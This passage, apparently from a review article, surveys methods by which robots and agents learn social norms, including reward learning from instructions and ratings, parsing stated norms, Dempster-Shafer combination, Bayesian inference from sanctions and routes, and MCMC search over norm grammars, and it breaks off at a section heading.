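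In a test with an invented log of one day in an office, COOL answered all the ownership questions correctly, compared with 33% when it couldn't look up who had handled what. But a language model wrote the log and people removed anything implausible, so it was probably tidier than a log from a real office. Borrowed objects remain difficult for a system that learns by watching, since a borrower and an owner can use a mug in the same way.

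Current models are fairly good at remembering who owns what once someone has said it. In one episode from Kim and colleagues, Margaret asks for her usual bowl, and the robot has to recall that she called the blue one hers and Arthur called the green one his. The best models from six developers passed an average of 87% of the episodes that test memory for such personal details.

Sometimes people don't agree on who the owner is. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns That?*, asked 108 people in China to divide 100 points among rival claimants in 42 disputes, such as who owns a necklace that one person made from another's gold. In 14 of the disputes, people fell into distinct camps. For a shared tent, one camp gave the original buyer 51 points and another gave the buyer all 100. Language models gave the buyer about 70, which matched neither camp. Baxter's ownership probabilities would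 not help here, because they measure how sure the robot is that someone is an owner, and people could still disagree about the tent even if the robot knew every fact about it.

### How far one correction should reach

When several rules fit, Baxter's search leaves the choice between them to chance. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Suppose a robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and someone says, "Not there." The person may want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge. If the laptop then moves to the middle of the table, the original spot is acceptable under the first rule but not under the second.

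Baxter would pick one rule and act on it, whereas CRAFT gives a weight to each of about 1,800 rules, all generated from a grammar that its designers wrote. After each verdict, the system multiplies the weight of every rule that predicted it by 0.95 and of every other rule by 0.05, then rescales the weights. One verdict can therefore change the ratio between two rules' weights by a factor of 19. "Not there" fits both explanations for the glass, so it leaves their relative weights unchanged, and the system can detect that it is uncertain which is right.

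CRAFT combines the rules with a memory of particular cases and a third predictor for requirements the grammar can't express. It relies on whichever has best predicted earlier verdicts. When a situation is nearly identical to a remembered one, it uses memory alone, much as Baxter checks its list of permissions for particular objects. CRAFT also records separately whether a movement failed and whether the person objected to it, so it doesn't learn a false rule about where glasses belong from dropping one.

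In simulated tests, a system using this combination scored higher than one using memory alone. It also asked fewer questions than language-model agents with a lasting memory, but some of those agents made fewer wrong moves and adapted better when the requirements changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adapting reliably to such changes remains an unsolved problem.

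## People teaching norms by instruction, feedback and plain statements

Baxter and CRAFT learn from whatever corrections people make. A group at Brown University first studied how people prefer to teach norms, then designed an algorithm to suit those preferences. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) set out the overall plan, in which developers collect the norms of the community where the robot will work, build them into a program, and let people correct the program before it controls a robot.

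### Collecting a community's norms

The first step produces a "starting norm base" for one community and one role, such as a nursing assistant in a hospital. Besides surveys, Malle and colleagues would use training materials, hospital manuals and interviews. Each norm has five parts:

norm = ⟨community, context, action, force, prevalence⟩

Force is how strongly people demand an action or object to it. It can range from −1 for the strictest prohibition, through 0 for a permission, to +1 for the strictest requirement. Prevalence is how much people comply. Separate numbers for force and prevalence let a robot represent a rule that everyone insists on but half the staff ignore. Malle and Chi (2024), in *Norm learning, teaching, and change*, later listed six such properties and asked which change when a person learns a norm.

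The researchers tested two ways of collecting norms, using the same tasks as the study of eight everyday scenes described earlier. People either typed norms for a picture or judged ready-made lists. Eighty people recruited online each typed norms for four scenes, with up to a minute per scene. On average, 77% of them typed a scene's most common prescription, but only 19% typed the tenth most common. Of the 100 people who judged lists, over 90% recognised a scene's own prescriptions. It therefore makes sense to collect candidate norms by asking people to type them, then confirm them with yes/no questions.

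This takes fairly little time. The typing took at most 320 minutes in total, or 40 minutes per scene. But the participants came from a general online marketplace, so their answers cover what people expect of restaurants or libraries in general, and a particular hospital ward would need its own survey.

The program then plays a "norm-learning game", at first without a body. A person sees a context, the program proposes a sequence of actions, and the person gives feedback on them. A bad proposal at this stage, such as wheeling a trolley into an occupied bathroom, can't hurt anyone. Later rounds use virtual reality, and a physical robot comes last. This progression largely addresses the worry about robots learning by trial and error on real people.

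### One reward function for two kinds of feedback

To learn from the game, the program must work out what feedback implies about the norms. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (Rosen, Hsiung and colleagues, 2022) treats the norms of a context as a reward function. For example, acceptable rooms might earn 1 and forbidden ones −3. The robot doesn't have access to the teacher's numbers, so it plans with its own estimates and adjusts them when the teacher's feedback doesn't fit its plans. Hsiung and colleagues, from the same group, give the formulas.

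The robot first calculates a value for each action, which is the total reward it expects from that action and whatever follows, with later rewards counting for less. It then turns the values into probabilities:

probability of an action = e^(value of that action) ÷ sum of e^(value) over all available actions

The best action is the most likely, but the other actions are still possible. A small change in a reward therefore causes a small change in behaviour, which lets the algorithm calculate how to adjust each reward.

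An instruction states the right action. The robot stores its instructions and looks for rewards that make them likely together:

likelihood of the instructions = product of the probabilities of all the instructed actions

A rating scores an action the robot has chosen, and the robot adjusts its rewards to reduce this loss:

loss = −rating × log(probability of the rated action)

A positive rating makes the action more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

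Suppose a care robot can reach the kitchen along a corridor or through a resident's bedroom. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that only the next move counts, that the corridor's reward stays at 0, and that the robot takes one full-sized adjustment step per lesson. The formulas then reduce to two updates for the bedroom's reward:

after "Take the corridor": new reward = old reward − probability of the shortcut

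after a rating of the shortcut: new reward = old reward + rating × (1 − probability of the shortcut)

| Lesson | Reward for the bedroom | Probability of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 50% |
| The teacher says "Take the corridor" | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 38% |
| The robot takes the shortcut anyway and gets a rating of −2 | −0.5 − 2 × 0.62 = −1.74 | 15% |

Both lessons change the same number, so their effects add up. If the robot had started by choosing the corridor and received a rating of 1, that would have had exactly the same effect as the instruction.

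A low rating usually gives a robot less information than an instruction. If there are five routes, an instruction identifies a good one, whereas a low rating only eliminates one. The rating formula also isn't a true likelihood, which is why Hsiung and colleagues call it a "pseudo-loss". It uses the number to set how much the robot changes, without calculating how probable a −2 would be if bedrooms were forbidden. A teacher who gives −2 for every slip therefore changes the robot more than one who saves it for disasters, even if they hold the same norms. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern more generally, noting that different kinds of feedback may inform each other but each may carry its own bias.

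The final −1.74 is also ambiguous. It could mean that the community forbids entering bedrooms, or that one resident would rather the robot stayed out. Malle and colleagues had warned in 2020 that rewards don't separate a community's norms from personal preferences.

### Lessons from simulated teachers

Hsiung and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid of 50 coloured squares. The robot had to learn rewards for five colours, reach the goal colour and avoid the prohibited ones. The teachers were programs that followed several strategies.

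One kind of teacher rated only the robot's latest move, comparing it with ideal behaviour. Robots that valued future rewards highly learned well from this teacher, reaching the goal with few rule violations. Another kind rated the robot's current behaviour as a whole, including its long-term consequences. Under this teacher, robots that valued future rewards highly reached the goal but broke many rules, while those that gave future rewards little weight broke few rules but rarely reached the goal. The robots treated every rating as applying only to their last move, so they misinterpreted the second teacher's feedback. People may well cause the same confusion, since "that was bad" can refer to a step or to the whole trip.

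When teachers mixed instructions with ratings of the latest move, the robots were good at both reaching the goal and avoiding violations. More instruction tended to reduce violations, while more rating tended to help the robots reach the goal. A mix of 70% instructions and 30% ratings gave the best compromise, although the exact proportions made only a modest difference.

These robots learned from many examples rather than a few. The simulated teacher responded at every step, for 100 episodes of up to 100 steps each. Even if each episode lasted only ten steps, the teacher would have given 1,000 lessons on five colours, far more than care home staff would be willing to give.

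Rosen and colleagues made learning faster and more successful by letting teachers say which rooms were acceptable, without having to comment on how the robot moved through each one. A single lesson about bedrooms then covers every step the robot takes inside them. This works because the designers had already divided the map into rooms, and it would not help with a norm about one corner of a room. The agent in Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* learns from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory or permitted in a given state. It must then take the obligatory ones, which leaves much less to learn by trial and error.

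### How people choose to teach

The group's experiments with people support the decision to accept both kinds of feedback. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, Chi and Malle (2023) had participants teach a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. The robot proposed actions, and participants chose whether to instruct it or evaluate its proposal; 89.5% used both methods. Their choices depended on how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done and how much progress it had made. A conference poster, *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023), reports that teachers' growing trust in the robot also influenced their choices.

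*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) reports that people who could either correct a robot's action or rate it as good or bad tended to correct it after an error and rate it after a success. A robot should therefore receive fewer corrections and more praise as it improves.

This habit suits the Brown algorithm because praise for a correct action works like an instruction to take it. Both kinds of feedback point the robot towards the right action, and low ratings, which are less informative, become rare. Hsiung and colleagues tested the algorithm only with simulated teachers, which mixed instructions and ratings at random. They think that people, who choose more systematically, might teach the robot even better or faster.

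Teaching a robot can also affect how much people trust it. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners* (2024), Chi and Malle randomly assigned participants to teach or only supervise a virtual healthcare robot over 15 trials. The robot made many mistakes at first and almost none by the end. Teachers lost less trust than supervisors during the early mistakes, and they gained more trust in how the robot would perform on additional tasks. They also took more of the credit for its improvement, even when it learned slowly.

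The experimenters controlled how the robot improved, so the 15 trials don't measure how quickly any algorithm learns. The trials show that people can feel responsible for progress that would have happened anyway. A care home should therefore test what its robot has learned rather than rely on the impressions of the staff who taught it.

*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* found that people spent more time teaching robots that made errors and commented in more detail on particular parts of the robots' movements. A robot that starts with a good norm base saves its teachers some of this work, but only by shifting it to the people who answered the surveys.

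### From a sentence to a stored norm

People can also state the norm directly. Olson and Forbus, at Northwestern University's Qualitative Reasoning Group, built a program that learns norms from such statements. It runs in Companion, a cognitive architecture (a general framework for programs that combine language, memory and reasoning).

Suppose a friend says, "Do not eat on the bus." A parser first translates the sentence into a logical form that negates the whole description of an eating event on a bus. If a word has several meanings, the parser keeps them all for now.

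Hand-written rules then search this translation for an evaluation, a behaviour and a place. The negated command signals that the behaviour is impermissible. The behaviour has to be something a person can do, which removes some of the remaining meanings. In "You can run in the park", for example, "run" can't refer to running water. If the sentence doesn't include a place, the rules fill in a general one.

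The result is a record called a norm frame:

| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | On a bus |
| Behaviour | Eating |
| Evaluation | Impermissible |
| Prevalence | Empty |

Finally, the system checks whether it already has a frame for eating on a bus. If so, it adds the sentence to that frame as evidence. Otherwise, it stores the new frame.

The prevalence slot is for statements about what people do, such as "People rarely eat on the bus." Like the Brown group, Olson and Forbus separate what people demand from what they do, so the system can learn both that one should not steal and that people sometimes steal.

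The evaluation depends heavily on the verb. "Should", "must" and plain commands such as "Walk in the hallway" count as obligations, while "can" and "may" mark an action as optional, because a speaker who thought it was required would presumably have said so.

### Five opinions about eating on the bus

Olson and Forbus imagine a learner that hears from five sources about eating on the bus. It gives each statement the usual mass of 0.9 and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. It combines the sources with Dempster's rule, which multiplies the masses of compatible answers, discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The intervals below follow from that rule. "Permitted" here covers both optional and obligatory.

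| Source | Statement | Interval for "eating is permitted" |
|---|---|---|
| Bus driver | You may eat | [0.90, 1.00] |
| A friend | You should not eat | [0.47, 0.53] |
| Another friend | Do not eat | [0.08, 0.09] |
| A stranger | You should eat | [0.15, 0.16] |
| A sign | You can eat | [0.52, 0.52] |

The system accepts a norm when the midpoint of its interval is at least 0.9. After the second friend's statement, it accepts that eating is forbidden. After all five sources, it accepts neither that eating is permitted nor that it is forbidden, which seems reasonable. The order of the statements does not affect the final result, whereas the library learner gave recent answers more weight.

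However, the result depends on how the system interprets "may" and "can". It treats the driver and the stranger as contradicting each other because one calls eating optional and the other calls it obligatory, although neither objects to it. If "may" and "can" meant "optional or obligatory", the same five sentences would produce a final interval of about [0.91, 0.91], and the system would conclude that eating is permitted.

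The rule also handles large groups badly. When people take two opposing sides, each extra statement multiplies the odds in favour of its side by about ten, regardless of how many people have already spoken. If 501 people say eating is optional and 500 say it is forbidden, the system assigns a probability of about 91% to its being optional, the same as if two people had said optional and one had said forbidden. The library learner would report a nearly even split.

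Dempster's rule produces this result because it treats the statements as independent and slightly unreliable reports about a single correct answer. Even a small majority among such reports is convincing. But a community divided over eating on the bus has no single answer for people to report, and a newcomer needs to know about the division.

The system also gives every source equal weight, including the stranger. But it records the source of each piece of evidence, so a designer could give the driver more weight. A later paper by Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) makes the person who holds a norm part of the norm. If Leo thinks nobody should cook in the morning and his flatmate disagrees, a system can then store two norms instead of one norm with contradictory evidence. The paper also sets out strategies for resolving such conflicts.

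### What one sentence buys

Olson and Forbus tested the system on 235 simple sentences. Of these, 100 stated a norm or a habit, some adapted from etiquette books. The other 135 stated neither, though some came close, such as "Karli yelled in the library." The system recognised all 100 and wrongly found norms in four of the others, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 96%. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned.

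These results show that the system stores norms reliably, but they are weaker evidence that it understands them. Each question was about a sentence the system had already processed, and it interpreted both with the same rules. If it had mistaken a recital for some other event in both the sentence and the question, its answer would still have matched.

Plain statements are very sample-efficient, since the system needs only one sentence per norm, while the robots on the grid had hundreds of signals available. The speaker has already decided which actions and places the norm covers, and the system's knowledge base supplies the concepts. Saying the sentence takes a few seconds, but the speaker has to think of the rule first, which is harder with prohibitions.

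Much of the effort moves to the developers, who write the interpretation rules and maintain the knowledge base. The learner also takes each sentence literally. If it is told not to smoke in a house, it doesn't infer that it shouldn't smoke in a coffee shop. The group's 2026 system can, however, extend a ban to special cases of the forbidden action, as it did with Karli's medical records.

### When teachers disagree or are wrong

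When people disagree, a robot that learns rewards from their instructions behaves inconsistently. Suppose seven out of ten people tell the care robot to take the corridor and three tell it to take the shortcut through the bedroom. In the simplified example above, the rewards that best fit these instructions make the robot take the shortcut 30% of the time. If people split evenly, it will take the shortcut half the time, as it did before any teaching. A robot that always chose the most likely action would follow the majority, but it would have no record that anyone objected. Hsiung and colleagues leave disagreement to future work and suggest that the robot could ask people to resolve it.

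Teachers can also agree on a norm that is wrong. The Northwestern learner would originally have accepted that stealing was fine if enough people said so. Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, tested a remedy in an "Inverted World". They took descriptions of bad behaviour from research on moral development and taught the system the opposite of each norm. For example, they taught it that hitting people and eating with one's fingers were obligatory.

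One version of the system has five built-in principles. Four forbid harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and restricting their access to resources, and the fifth requires helping them. Before adopting a norm it has been taught, this version checks whether a principle already settles the question. If people say that kicking dogs is good, it infers that a dog is an agent, that kicking an agent harms it and that harming agents is forbidden, and it keeps that verdict whatever else they say.

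| What the system should do in the Inverted World | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|
| Reject reversed moral prohibitions | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Reject reversed moral obligations | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Adopt reversed conventions | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The single convention it refused to adopt concerned talking back to a teacher, which its knowledge base connected with harm.

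The principles handle prohibitions much better than obligations because a ban on harming people covers every way of harming them, while a duty to help people doesn't require every possible kind of help. The system can't derive from that duty that one must help a particular injured person, so it had no way to reject the instruction not to help, which is a serious gap for a care robot.

The perfect score on prohibitions is also partly due to the setup. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether an action was a moral matter, Olson and Forbus chose the label that fitted their principles, and they added missing concepts to the knowledge base by hand. Real cases will be less clear-cut. Surgeons must cut people to cure them, so a duty to cure can conflict with the ban on harm. Olson and Forbus consider such contradictions useful because they reveal genuine dilemmas, but the robot must still choose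 an action.

The moral principles don't protect against false teaching about ordinary local norms, which are most of what a newcomer to a care home has to learn. The system adopted nearly every reversed convention, as its designers intended, because conventions can differ from place to place. If a mischievous resident tells the robot that people here join the snack queue at the front, the principles won't stop it from believing this. Other residents would have to correct it, or it would have to notice how they react when it joins at the front.

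## Inferring norms from sanctions and chosen routes

A robot that pushes into the snack queue could learn from the residents' reactions. It could also learn without offending anyone, by watching what happens when somebody else pushes in. In 2016, Cranefield and colleagues built an observer that learns this way. It watches agents travel through a network of places, records where they are sanctioned, and scores each possible norm against the hypothesis that there is no norm. It combines two older methods, one that needs agents to break norms and one that needs agents to follow them.

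### Mining sanctions

In *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013) simulate a park where some visitors drop litter and others yell or shake their heads at them. A new agent doesn't know the rule but can recognise disapproval. Whenever it sees a sanction, it looks back at the last few events and uses data mining to find actions that often come before sanctions.

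In one example with ten sanctions, littering occurs shortly before all ten and walking before only four. But eating also occurs before all ten, because visitors have to eat before they have any litter to drop. The newcomer can't tell from this pattern which of the two is forbidden, so it asks another agent whether littering is against the rules.

The newcomer could often work this out by counting the meals that nobody objected to, but the algorithm examines only what happened before a sanction. It also learns nothing in a park where everyone uses the bins. If sanctions stop because everyone has accepted the norm, the newcomer may delete a norm it had learned. Sanctions also motivate compliance, as Oldenburg and Tan point out, so more effective sanctions leave the algorithm fewer examples to learn from.

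### Comparing routes

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes a method from 2013 that learns from compliance instead. The observer works out where a traveller is going, lists the other ways to get there and compares them with the route the traveller took. If people flying from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London but never do, there may be a rule against it. Any place they pass through must be allowed, and one they always pass through may be obligatory.

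This reasoning fails as soon as somebody breaks a norm, since a single traveller who changes in London permanently rules out a norm against changing there. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore added a version that counts how often the evidence fits each norm and how often it doesn't, and accepts the norm if the ratio is high enough. Cranefield and colleagues say this version needs too much memory for problems of any reasonable size.

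In an unpublished test on a simulated road network, the basic method found the real norms when every driver complied. But after only a few trips, it also inferred many false obligations, because it treated places that all the drivers had happened to pass through as places they had to visit.

### Six forms of norm

The 2016 observer represents the world as a graph, a set of points (nodes) with links between them. A node can stand for any situation and a link for any action, but it is easiest to think of rooms and doors. The observer considers every norm that fits one of six forms:

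| Form | Meaning | Example in a care home |
|---|---|---|
| eventually(n) | Visit n at some point | Visitors must stop at the front desk |
| never(n) | Don't visit n | Stay out of the medicine room |
| next(c, n) | From c, go straight to n | Go straight from the laundry to the washroom |
| not next(c, n) | Don't go straight from c to n | Don't go straight from the garden to the dining room |
| eventually(c, n) | After c, visit n at some point | After the sickroom, visit the washroom |
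| never(c, n) | After c, don't visit n | After the sickroom, stay out of the kitchen |

### What a sanction is worth

For each step of a trip, the observer checks whether the step breaks a candidate norm and whether anybody reacted. Its designers supply three probabilities:

- d, the chance that someone notices a violation
- s, the chance that a violation leads to a sanction once someone has noticed it
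- u, the chance of a stray punishment at any step, for example out of spite

These give the likelihood of what the observer sees:

| | Sanction | No sanction |
|---|---|---|
| The step breaks the norm | u + (1 − u) × d × s | (1 − u) × (1 − d × s) |
| The step doesn't break it | u | 1 − u |

If there is no norm, no step can break one, so the bottom row applies throughout. Dividing the top row by the bottom row therefore gives the number by which the odds of the norm change. Cranefield and colleagues set d and s to 0.99 and u to 0.01:

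sanctioned breach: (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 98

unsanctioned breach: 0.99 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1/50

The observer starts each norm at odds of 1 to 2. On this calculation, a single sanction raises them to 49 to 1.

However, one sanction usually fits several norms. Suppose someone walks from the garden through the corridor into the kitchen and is scolded there. The rule could be "never enter the kitchen", "don't go straight from the corridor to the kitchen" or "stay out of the kitchen after the garden", and the odds of all three rise by the same factor of 98. If the trip ends in the kitchen, the odds of every obligation to visit a place the person missed also rise by that factor.

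The absence of sanctions, which sanction mining does not use as evidence, helps to distinguish between these candidates. If someone else enters the kitchen from the lounge and nobody objects, the odds of "never enter the kitchen" fall by a factor of 50, while those of the other two prohibitions stay the same.

### How much depends on reliable sanctions

The observer can learn so much from one reaction only because its designers told it that people notice and punish almost every violation, and hardly ever punish anything else. Other assumptions lead to much slower learning:

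| Assumption | A sanctioned breach multiplies the odds by | An unsanctioned breach multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 98% of violations punished, stray punishments at 1% of steps (the paper's settings) | 98 | 0.02 |
| 25% punished, stray punishments at 1% | 26 | 0.75 |
| 10% punished, stray punishments at 5% | 2.9 | 0.9 |

The last row is probably closer to a care home, where staff are busy and residents are sometimes grumpy. One sanctioned breach under the paper's settings provides as much evidence for a norm as five would under that row's settings, and one unsanctioned breach counts against a norm as much as about 37 would.

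In such a home, an observer that assumed the paper's settings would soon conclude that a real norm doesn't exist, which is worse than learning it slowly. If people punish one violation in ten, the observer will see about nine unpunished violations for every punished one, and each of the nine divides the odds that the norm exists by 50. The tests used the same three probabilities throughout, so the observer never faced a community less strict than it expected.

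The calculation also treats stray punishments as unrelated accidents. If one resident scolds anybody who sits in his favourite chair, two scoldings multiply the estimated odds that the house has a rule against it by about 9,600, even though the rule is only his. Cranefield and colleagues suggest giving less weight to sanctions from agents whose judgement seems unreliable, but leave this to future work.

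### What a route is worth

The observer also learns from the routes people choose. It assumes that an agent first decides whether to comply, then picks at random from the routes that are open to it. If all routes are equally attractive, the probability of seeing a particular compliant route is:

probability = share who comply ÷ number of compliant routes + share who don't ÷ number of all routes

For a route that breaks the norm, only the second part counts.

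Suppose one of the four routes to the dining room goes through the lounge, and the candidate norm is "never enter the lounge". With 99% compliance, each of the other three routes has a probability of 0.99 ÷ 3 + 0.01 ÷ 4 = 0.3325 if the norm holds and 0.25 if it doesn't. One trip that avoids the lounge multiplies the odds that the norm holds by only 1.33, so it takes about 16 such trips to raise them as much as one sanction does. A trip through the lounge divides the odds by 100.

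The observer multiplies the two kinds of evidence. If someone walks through the lounge and is scolded, the scolding raises the odds that a norm forbids this by a factor of 98, but the route lowers them by a factor of 100, so they hardly change. This happens because an observer that expects almost perfect compliance considers a violation about as unlikely as an undeserved scolding. Sanctions are most useful to an observer that expects people to break norms. If it expects 30% of agents to ignore them, the same trip multiplies the odds by about 29.

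### Learning from 20 trips

Cranefield and colleagues tested the observer on a random graph with 35 nodes and seven real norms, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. The observer then planned its own trips. As before, precision and recall are calculated over plans instead of norms.

| Trips observed | Precision / recall, 1% violations | Precision / recall, 30% violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% / 43% | 40% / 31% |
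| 5 | 60% / 86% | 53% / 78% |
| 10 | 64% / 92% | 61% / 89% |
| 20 | 65% / 96% | 67% / 85% |

With 1% violations, recall doubled within five trips, so the observer quickly stopped avoiding things that were allowed. Precision hardly improved, and even after 20 trips about a third of the observer's plans broke a norm. An agent that ignored norms altogether would have a recall of 100%, but Cranefield and colleagues don't report its precision, so it is hard to tell how much the learned norms helped.

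The way the observer chooses norms probably explains part of this pattern. It almost always adopted the 18 candidates with the highest odds, even if the evidence was against them. There were only seven real norms, so at least 11 of these candidates must have been wrong, although some may have had the same effect as a real norm or done no harm. After a single trip, many candidates must still have had similar odds, so the observer would have adopted several pointless restrictions.

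With 1% violations, about four in five runs of 20 trips contained no violation at all. The observer must have learned mainly by ruling out norms that people broke without anyone objecting. When violations rose to 30%, sanctions made more difference, improving precision but lowering recall. (The paper's conclusion says sanctions improve recall, but its results say the opposite.)

Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, reran this test and counted 1,932 candidate norms. They also noted that the graph was a tree. A tree has no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two points. The test therefore gave the observer little chance to learn from the routes people avoided.

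### The comparison with the older methods

The older methods did far worse on the same task. These are the results after 20 trips:

| Method | Precision / recall, 1% violations | 30% violations | 100% violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian observer | 65% / 96% | 67% / 85% | 57% / 74% |
| Sanction mining | 45% / 5% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| Plan recognition | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The zeros mean that these methods inferred so many restrictions that they rejected every plan that complied with the real norms. Oddly, both failed even under the conditions they were designed for. Sanction mining, which needs violations, scored zero when violations were most common, and plan recognition scored zero even when nearly everyone complied.

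Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods may have done worse because they couldn't detect some of the real norms, which all came from the six forms that the researchers' own observer uses. They consider the comparison valid because they scored behaviour instead of the wording of norms. That deals with norms that have the same effect in different words, but it doesn't help a method that cannot represent a norm. They also don't mention giving sanction mining its usual final step of asking another agent. The results are good evidence that the Bayesian observer suits this task better, but they probably exaggerate its advantage.

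### Searching an unlimited set of norms

The 2016 observer has to list all its candidate norms in advance, which limits how complicated they can be. Cranefield and Dhiman replaced the list with a grammar that builds norms piece by piece. It can produce an obligation or a prohibition, with or without a permission that serves as an exception. An obligation can depend on a chain of earlier moves of any length, so the number of possible norms is infinite.

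A program can't score infinitely many norms, so Cranefield and Dhiman used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to sample them. The program starts with a random norm and, at each step, tries replacing a random part of it. It usually switches to the new version if that version is better, given its prior probability and how well it explains the observations, and only occasionally if it is worse. After enough steps, the share of time the program has spent on each norm should match that norm's probability. The prior gives "no norm" a probability of 50% and favours short, general norms over long, specific ones.

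They tested this on a simulated robot arm that moves five blocks into three zones. Under the norm, after the arm puts a red block in zone 1, it must put the next block in zone 2, except that square blocks may also go in zone 3. Without a norm, the arm chooses each zone with probability 1/3. If the arm always complies, seeing a round block go to zone 2 triples the odds of this norm, while seeing a square block go to either permitted zone multiplies them by only 1.5.

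When the arm ignored the norm in at most about a quarter of its runs, the most probable norm the program found was the real one or an equivalent. With more rule-breaking, "no norm" was sometimes the better explanation. If the arm instead followed the norm the program had visited most often, its precision was between 77% and 98% and its recall between 88% and 98%, even with 55% rule-breaking.

The same method did about as well as the 2016 observer on the old test. With 1% violations, its precision was 68% and its recall 90%, and with 30% violations it was slightly worse on both measures. The larger set of norms therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on that test, but precision was still low.

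The probabilities the program assigned to norms were less reliable. Ten separate searches should have come to agree over time, but a standard measure of their disagreement rose from 1.05 to 1.24 instead of falling towards 1. A robot could use the best norm from such a search, but it shouldn't rely on the probability attached to it. In the block task, Cranefield and Dhiman varied only the amount of rule-breaking, so their results don't show how few observations would be enough.

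### Learning the exceptions

Exceptions to a norm can have their own exceptions. For example, a care robot should stay out of bedrooms unless a resident calls for help, but even then, it should stay out if a nurse is already there. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) extracts norms with such nested exceptions from records of past decisions.

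The method represents considerations as a graph in which one can attack another. In the bedroom example, "a resident called" attacks the ban, and "a nurse is there" attacks "a resident called". For each new situation, the program keeps only the considerations that apply and accepts those whose attackers have all been defeated. The program therefore drops the ban when a resident has called, unless a nurse is there.

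An algorithm called ARIA builds the graph. It starts with only the decision to be explained, such as whether to enter, and tries one attack at a time. It selects the graph that gets the fewest past decisions wrong and breaks ties in favor of fewer attacks.

ARIA correctly predicted an average of 91.5% of new cases across six standard datasets, compared with 89.5% for a support vector machine, an established statistical classifier. Its lead came entirely from a dataset on heart disease. The six datasets covered subjects such as wine, flowers and votes in the US Congress, not social norms. ARIA reached 98.4% accuracy on 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose who should survive a self-driving car's accident.

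ARIA trained on 70% of each dataset, over 100 labelled decisions even for the smallest, so this isn't few-shot learning. The Moral Machine results also show how hard it is to learn exceptions. Alcaraz tried two versions of ARIA, and both favoured people crossing the road legally. In one version's graph, the number of children involved could override this preference, while the other's graph allowed no exceptions. Both graphs were 98.4% accurate on the same test cases, so there was no way to tell from the data whether the exception existed.

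### What the observer has to know already

The 2016 observer needs information on where each traveller is going, which routes are available and what makes a route attractive. If residents avoid the garden because it is muddy, an observer that treats all routes as equally pleasant will rate a rule against the garden as increasingly likely. The formula allows for preferences between routes, but the tests gave every route the same weight.

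Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, replaced the list of known plans with a statistical model of which events usually follow which. They studied news reports of how governments treated each other over a year, and counted expressions of disapproval, rejections and reductions in relations as sanctions. They scored 1,640 candidate norms, and a model with norms explained the events significantly better than one without. However, they had 513,906 sequences of events to learn from, many more than a care robot would see in its first week.

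The observer must also recognise a sanction. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tested this with language models in simulated group chats that had a hidden norm. After a sanction, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, apologised or otherwise backed down 84% of the time, and the weakest, Mistral Medium 3.1, 58%. Across models, the rate was 80% after direct criticism but 61% after mockery. An observer that misses a sarcastic remark will record an unsanctioned breach and count it as evidence against the norm.

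*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that use sanctions to train a classifier to label behaviour as approved or disapproved, which removes the need to list candidate norms. But the agents can see every sanction in the community, and people can check or correct a written rule more easily than a classifier's output.

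Cranefield and colleagues, by contrast, score explicit norms one at a time, as do Murali and colleagues. This keeps the calculation simple but can miss how norms interact. If the only ways from the lobby to the dining room are through the lounge or the corridor, a ban on the lounge has the same effect on these trips as an obligation to take the corridor. The two norms therefore get the same odds, and the observer may adopt both. Adopting both does no harm until the corridor is closed for cleaning and a third route opens through the garden, which the ban would allow but the obligation would not.

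Finally, the conditions in these norms refer only to where an agent is or has been. Suppose residents object to people walking through the lounge during a film but not at other times. Based on the sanctions alone, an observer that sees one sanctioned walk and one unsanctioned walk multiplies the odds that the lounge is off limits by 98 and divides them by 50, so the two observations nearly cancel out. Designers could add a separate node for "the lounge during a film", but only if they already knew films matter.

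## Learning a community's rules by watching its members

Oldenburg and Tan built a learner that learns norms just by watching ordinary behaviour, in a world where nobody punishes anyone. Unlike the 2016 observer's norms, these can depend on an agent's role, on whose land an apple grows or on how dirty a river is.

### Apples, a river and three roles

The world combines several games from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of simulated multiplayer games. Agents walk around a grid, gaining 1 point for each apple they eat and losing 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so little regrows in an orchard that agents have stripped. A river gets dirtier over time, which slows the growth of apples until an agent cleans it.

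Each agent has a marked territory, but nothing physically stops others from entering and eating there. An agent's appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". The experienced agents follow five norms. They must not take apples from someone else's territory or from a nearly empty orchard. Farmers must pay cleaners in apples, and the other two norms are obligations concerning cleaning the river.

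### One set of norms for everyone

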